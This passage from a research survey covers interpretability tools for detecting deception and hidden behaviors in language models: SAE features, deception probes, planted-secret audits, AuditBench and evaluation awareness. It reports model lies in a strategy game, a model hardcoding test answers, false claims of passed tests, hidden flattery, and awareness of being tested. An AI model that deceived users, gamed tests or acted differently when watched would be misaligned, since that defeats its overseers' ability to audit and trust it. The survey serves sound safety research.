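Retraining measures influence more directly. Using the same Wikipedia data as Akyürek and colleagues, Yu and colleagues chose 50 facts, removed 11,522 training examples and retrained the model. Removing examples selected with TRAK lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by 8 percentage points with TRAK's usual score and by 40 with log-odds. Removing all those annotated as stating one of the facts, also 11,522 examples, lowered accuracy by only 9 points.

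This supports Chang and colleagues' distinction between stating a fact and changing an answer. But removing the examples TRAK selected using log-odds also lowered accuracy by 12 points on other facts about the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces. Some of those examples had probably taught the model what kind of answer to give. Sindlinger and colleagues also retrained small models without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

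### Which distortions come from frequency?

Length and surface overlap can distort a ranking even if every fact appears equally often, so correcting for frequency alone would not remove them:

| Source of distortion | Documents that rank too high | Correction | Due to frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | Long or badly predicted ones | Unit normalization | No |
| Averaging over tokens | Short ones | Scoring only the top tokens | No |
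| Surface overlap | Ones that share the query's format or wording | Less weight on gradient directions common to many queries | Partly |
| Repetition across documents | Unrelated ones, when each supporting document has a small score | Log-odds and top tokens, for some methods | Yes |

A feature dictionary is more likely to have a feature for a common concept, but training-data attribution may give a document less credit for stating a common fact. CATT doesn't fully establish this, because every fact in a given dataset had the same number of documents. A better test would mix rare and common facts in one dataset and compare how well each method finds their sources.

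### Tracing unsafe behavior to training data

These distortions also affect how we should interpret attempts to find the training data that makes a model unsafe. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The gradients of insecure examples tended to be more similar to those of the harmful answers than the gradients of secure ones were, with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. The secure and insecure examples looked very similar on the surface, so format is unlikely to explain the Mistral result.

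The team then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by their gradient similarity to a collection of unsafe responses, and removed the top 20%. They trained a small Qwen model on the rest and attacked it by adding optimized strings to harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model trained on the full dataset. Removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe made almost no difference (47.3%). The gradient filter also did better than random removal in all three model families tested.

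Surface features could still explain some of the filter's choices in Tulu 3, where the examples were not matched. Reddy and colleagues argue that the filter doesn't simply remove short responses, because the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the 11 major subsets, but length could still have some effect. The filter also removed many simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems, and it removed English examples more often than examples in other major languages.

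One way to control for format is to subtract each example's similarity to *safe* answers to the same prompts. Reddy and colleagues tested an earlier filter that does this, and models trained on data from that filter were easier to attack than models trained on data from the new one. However, the two filters also summarized the unsafe responses differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

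The attack results are good evidence that the removed examples together made the models less safe, but much weaker evidence about any particular kind of example. Reddy and colleagues suggest testing each kind separately, for instance by removing only the math examples that contain Python errors and retraining the model.

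## Are concepts that matter for alignment among those missed?

Interpretability tools miss some concepts that matter for alignment, but there is little evidence that rarity is the cause. Dictionaries contain many features for deception as a subject, because people often write about it. But they may lack features for a model's own deception, which could be almost absent from their training text. Most published tests cannot show whether rarity is the cause, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and made sure it happened often.

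### Text about deception and deception by the model

Text about deception, such as a spy novel, is different from a model deceiving someone. A model that tells a user "all tests passed" without having run any is deceiving the user, even though that sentence doesn't mention lying. Similarly, exam guides are common online, but text about tests is different from a model recognizing that its own conversation is a test.

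The model's own deception may be especially rare in the data used to fit an SAE. When a model processes other people's writing on web pages, it isn't answering anyone, so it has little opportunity to deceive.

How much this matters depends on whether the model uses the same direction to represent lies described in text and its own lies. If it does, a feature learned from spy novels will also fire when the model lies. If it doesn't, the model's own lies need a separate feature, which the SAE will probably leave out if such lies are rare enough in its training data.

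The two directions could also partly overlap. Suppose the model's own deception adds a vector of length 1 to the activations, and the cosine between this vector and the direction for fictional deception is 0.3. The fiction feature can then account for 0.3², or 9%, of the vector's squared length. Unrelated features or the reconstruction error make up the other 91%. The fiction feature might fire, but too weakly for anyone to notice.

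Some overlap seems likely, because a model learns what lying is from human writing and may reuse that knowledge when it lies. Researchers can also oversample the model's own deception by instructing it to lie, but this helps only if the staged lies resemble the real ones.

### Safety-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, security flaws and backdoors, so these subjects were common enough for their dictionaries to capture. But the top-activating examples they show are mostly about people. The feature for sycophantic praise fires on characters flattering an emperor, and one for biding time fires on characters planning revenge.

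There is some evidence that such features also respond to real instances. The feature for security flaws fires both on discussions of vulnerable code and on the code itself. Templeton and colleagues therefore hope that an SAE trained on abstract discussion of a danger will also catch specific cases of it. If so, the rarity of those cases would matter much less. However, vulnerable code is common online, so the SAE may have learned this feature from instances as well as from discussion.

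Images are better evidence, because the SAEs were trained only on text and the backdoor feature still fired on pictures of hidden cameras. A feature can evidently respond to a kind of input that was missing from the SAE's training data if the model represents it the same way as something that was in the data.

Templeton and colleagues also artificially increased the activation of features. With the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activation, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. With the sycophantic-praise feature at the same setting, it lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". These experiments show that the features can cause the behavior, but not that they play a role when Claude deceives or flatters someone without this intervention.

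One case study did start from an untruthful answer that the model gave without steering. When asked to forget a word, Claude said it had, although its architecture does not allow it to forget on request. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers set the feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and said it could not forget it. Nobody had predicted that this feature would be involved. But the researchers already knew that the answer was false, and the feature's top examples describe ordinary human dilemmas, which are not rare.

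Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic warned against reading much into the mere existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Varied human writing includes many stories of betrayal, so it is unsurprising that a model trained on it has a feature for betrayal. Even a feature that fires during a conversation may have a harmless role. For example, the model might use a feature for dangerous AI to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless. The team said its work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety, and that when they activate was a more interesting question than whether they exist.

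### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features could help with a practical safety task, detecting users who ask a model for help with something harmful. They compared probes built on SAE features with ordinary linear probes, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn shortcuts.

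The training data combined harmful requests from one benchmark with harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks. They also made some harmful-sounding prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final, out-of-distribution test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless transformations, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. The training set had 4,046 examples and the final test had 3,850.

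The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features fit it and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The SAEs' training data was an obvious possible cause. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on its activations on web text formatted as user messages, not on its own conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also finetuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and finetuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

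They then added the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data, repeating them different numbers of times. In some runs they also reset a share of the features, in case the existing ones were too fixed to represent anything new. Neither change made a significant difference. This is the closest the study comes to a test of frequency, and it suggests that the remaining gap was not simply due to training the SAE on too few harmful prompts. But the results were noisy and the finetuning was short, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

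### Why the SAE probes fell short

The linear probe's success shows that the model's activations contained the information, so the failure came from the tool. The SAE's reconstruction lost some of it. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction did only 0.002 worse than one trained on the original activations on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 worse out of distribution. Chat finetuning reduced the out-of-distribution gap only to 0.039.

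A missing feature is only one possible explanation. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may combine many weaker signals that a small set of features cannot reproduce. The relevant features may exist but be poorly separated from others. An SAE may also represent shortcuts as well as it represents the real concept, in which case a probe with few features would not necessarily use the real one. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these, and they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

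The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because they helped clean the data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, since only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such differences before training either kind of probe. Without that step, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on new prompts.

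A later comparison on lies found a smaller difference. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 27B and on SAE features from the same layer. The feature probes generally did about as well as the activation probes or slightly worse. The main exception was lies told in response to a harmful request, where using features improved some of the scores. The SAE had therefore kept most of the information about deception but had not made deception easier to detect.

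### Do "deception" features fire when a model lies?

The most direct way to test the difference between deception and text about deception is to make a model lie and look at features with "deception" in their labels. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) did this with a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know its allegiance. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth, and the rule against lying carries no real penalty. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

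The team then examined Gemma Scope features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "misinformation in news contexts". Most did not activate during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down did not stop the model from lying about its role, although adjusting a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas.

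One would expect this if features learned from text about deception do not cover the model's own lies. But the labels may be too narrow, since a lie in a board game has little to do with misinformation in the news. The features may also be insensitive, or the model may represent the situation as playing a game rather than as deceiving anyone. The researchers call their findings preliminary. The findings would have been easier to interpret if the researchers had compared the same features in games where the model told the truth.

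DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts in which it could trade on inside information, and its SAE activations separated the cases where it traded from those where it refused. However, the most distinctive features concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation and financial transactions, so they may have reflected the prompts' wording rather than the model's decision.

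### Deception probes

A probe avoids the problem of labels, but its designer has to decide what counts as deception. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Its tests also include other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. These are needed because a probe may learn to detect only the kind of lie in its training data.

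*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) suggests this is a serious problem. It compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best general-purpose probe improved on the baseline AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised the improvement to 0.108. On artificial data, probes matched to a type of deception known in advance also tended to beat the baseline, but neither approach helps with a type that nobody has anticipated.

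Researchers train nearly all such probes on lies they requested. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested probes on falsehoods they had not planted. Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly, which shows they have the knowledge.

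The team trained its probes on 306 pairs of conversations about unrelated facts. The model gives exactly the same answer in both conversations of a pair, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but one user has asked for accurate information and the other for false information. The probes therefore cannot succeed by recognizing words in the answer. They still transferred to the censored subjects, where nobody had told the model to lie. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models, they did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answer, and for the larger one they did worse.

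The probe worked on a kind of falsehood missing from its training data, which is encouraging for rare concepts. The test was not entirely blind, though, because the researchers chose the wording of the training instructions partly by how well the probes did on a few censored questions.

Falsehoods were also common in the test by design. The team generated 960 questions and kept the 100 on which the larger model was least accurate. It set the probes' thresholds to allow false alarms on 1% of 10,000 ordinary responses. At that rate, nearly all alarms would be false if the model rarely lied in actual use.

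### Planted secrets

Audits of models with planted secrets are a harder test, because the auditor has to work out what is hidden. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for and received evidence from various tools.

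To choose which SAE features to show the auditor, the team adapted TF-IDF:

score(f) = average activation of f on the chosen tokens × log(1 ÷ share of all tokens on which f fires)

A feature that fires on half of all tokens gets a weight of 0.7, and one that fires on a millionth of them gets 13.8. If both fire equally strongly on the chosen tokens, the rare feature scores about 20 times as high. The weighting corrects for frequency in the report that the auditor reads, but not in the dictionary.

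The SAE features generally helped the auditor. The same information from the original models, which had no secret, usually did not, so the signal came from the secret. But making a model continue an answer that began "My secret is:" or similar words worked better overall, and succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of secret. Tools that read activations did worse when the auditor asked about the secret directly, because the model could refuse without using the secret. Cywiński and colleagues note that the activations then contained the secret in only a fraction of the responses.

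A correction to the experiment provides rare evidence about frequency. The team first trained two kinds of model, including one that gave hints about a secret word, without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations toward the secret and made tools that read activations unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. The team later added ten unrelated examples for every example involving the secret. An audit can therefore look much more successful when the hidden concept affects nearly everything the model does. The correction changed the audited model's training data, not the SAE's, so it does not show what happens when a concept is rare in the SAE's data.

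Casademunt and colleagues also tried SAEs on the censored Qwen3 models. They trained dictionaries of about 65,000 features on 500 million tokens, 90% from web pages and 10% from chats. They added no data about the censored subjects. Most of the features that turned up were tied to the specific tokens that activated them. A few were more informative. For example, a feature for handing out leaflets fired on a question about Falun Gong protests.

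This result may have occurred because the dictionary lacked rare concepts, but the labels could also explain it. Before labelling the features, the team removed passages with keywords about the censored subjects so that the examples wouldn't give away the answers. A feature for one of those subjects might therefore have existed without a recognizable label. A concept that made up one token in a million would have appeared about 500 times in the SAE's training data, so some relevant concepts may have been common enough to learn.

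### Hidden behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

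SAEs did help in some cases. One model had learned a bias against AI regulation from fictional documents describing its behavior. An agent that could only chat with the model found the bias in one of 16 runs. Adding an SAE raised this to eight, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. But three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

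The SAE tool examined activations from only 50 generic prompts. That may be enough to find a behavior that affects most answers, but not one that depends on a particular situation. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Having the model generate users' messages helped the agent find this, because it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that read activations helped. If the generic prompts did not mention Anthropic, the relevant features may not have activated, even if the dictionary was good.

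In another case, the agent had relevant evidence but did not know how to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

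These hidden behaviors were not rare in the models' training. For the models trained on example conversations, half of the 6,000 conversations in the main training stage showed the behavior. A tendency that arose by accident from a handful of documents might leave a much fainter trace.

### Awareness of being tested

Developers now use interpretability in their own safety assessments. Anthropic first did so in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses showed the model was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. Anthropic also reported that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

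The November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 measured this awareness. As cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

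These tools therefore don't generally miss awareness of being tested. But the investigators had defined it in advance, and it is common and usually correct in an audit, because every transcript is a test. The result doesn't show how well the same tools would find such awareness in ordinary use, where it may be much rarer. The 43% is also based on the judge's reading of the evidence rather than a count of known cases, so it can't be used to work out how many cases the tools missed. cheema adds that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

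### Rare concepts that nobody has looked for

The studies differ in how much the investigators knew, but hardly any of them varied how often the concept occurred:

| Test | What the investigators knew | How often the concept occurred | Was its frequency varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent (Smith and colleagues) | The concept | In one of the two classes | Yes, in the SAE's data, with no clear effect |
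| Lies in a game (DeLeeuw and colleagues) | The concept | Often, by design | No |
| Planted secrets (Cywiński and colleagues) | The kind of secret | In many responses | Only in the audited models' training |
| Hidden behaviors (Sheshadri and colleagues) | That something was hidden | From most responses to special situations | No |
| Censored subjects (Casademunt and colleagues) | The subjects | Often, by design | No |
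| Awareness of being tested (cheema) | The concept | In 43% of transcripts | No |

The hardest concepts to find are rare ones that nobody has thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, a specialized SAE needs a seed of relevant text, and attribution needs a prompt on which the behavior occurs. A general dictionary needs none of these, which is its main advantage here, but it is also the tool most likely to leave out a rare concept.

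Suppose a model sabotages one coding task in ten million, in a way no one has anticipated. An audit of 10,000 randomly chosen tasks would have about a 0.1% chance of including at least one case. An audit of ten million would have a 63% chance, but someone would still have to recognize the sabotage.

Even if a dictionary had a feature for the sabotage, finding it would be difficult, because its label could only describe the passages in the sample, which might all come from thrillers. The feature would then look like the many other features for treachery that one expects in any model trained on human stories. Labelling every feature would be affordable. At EleutherAI's estimated price, labels for all 12 million alive features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $10,000.

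Auditors can make rare behavior more common without knowing exactly what they are looking for. They can place the model in many unusual situations, especially ones where it would gain from misbehaving, and record its activations there. The success of varied prompts in AuditBench suggests this is worthwhile. However, a model that recognizes a contrived situation as a test may behave differently than it would in real use, so the behavior auditors are looking for could remain rare in the data they collect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more widespread than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected.
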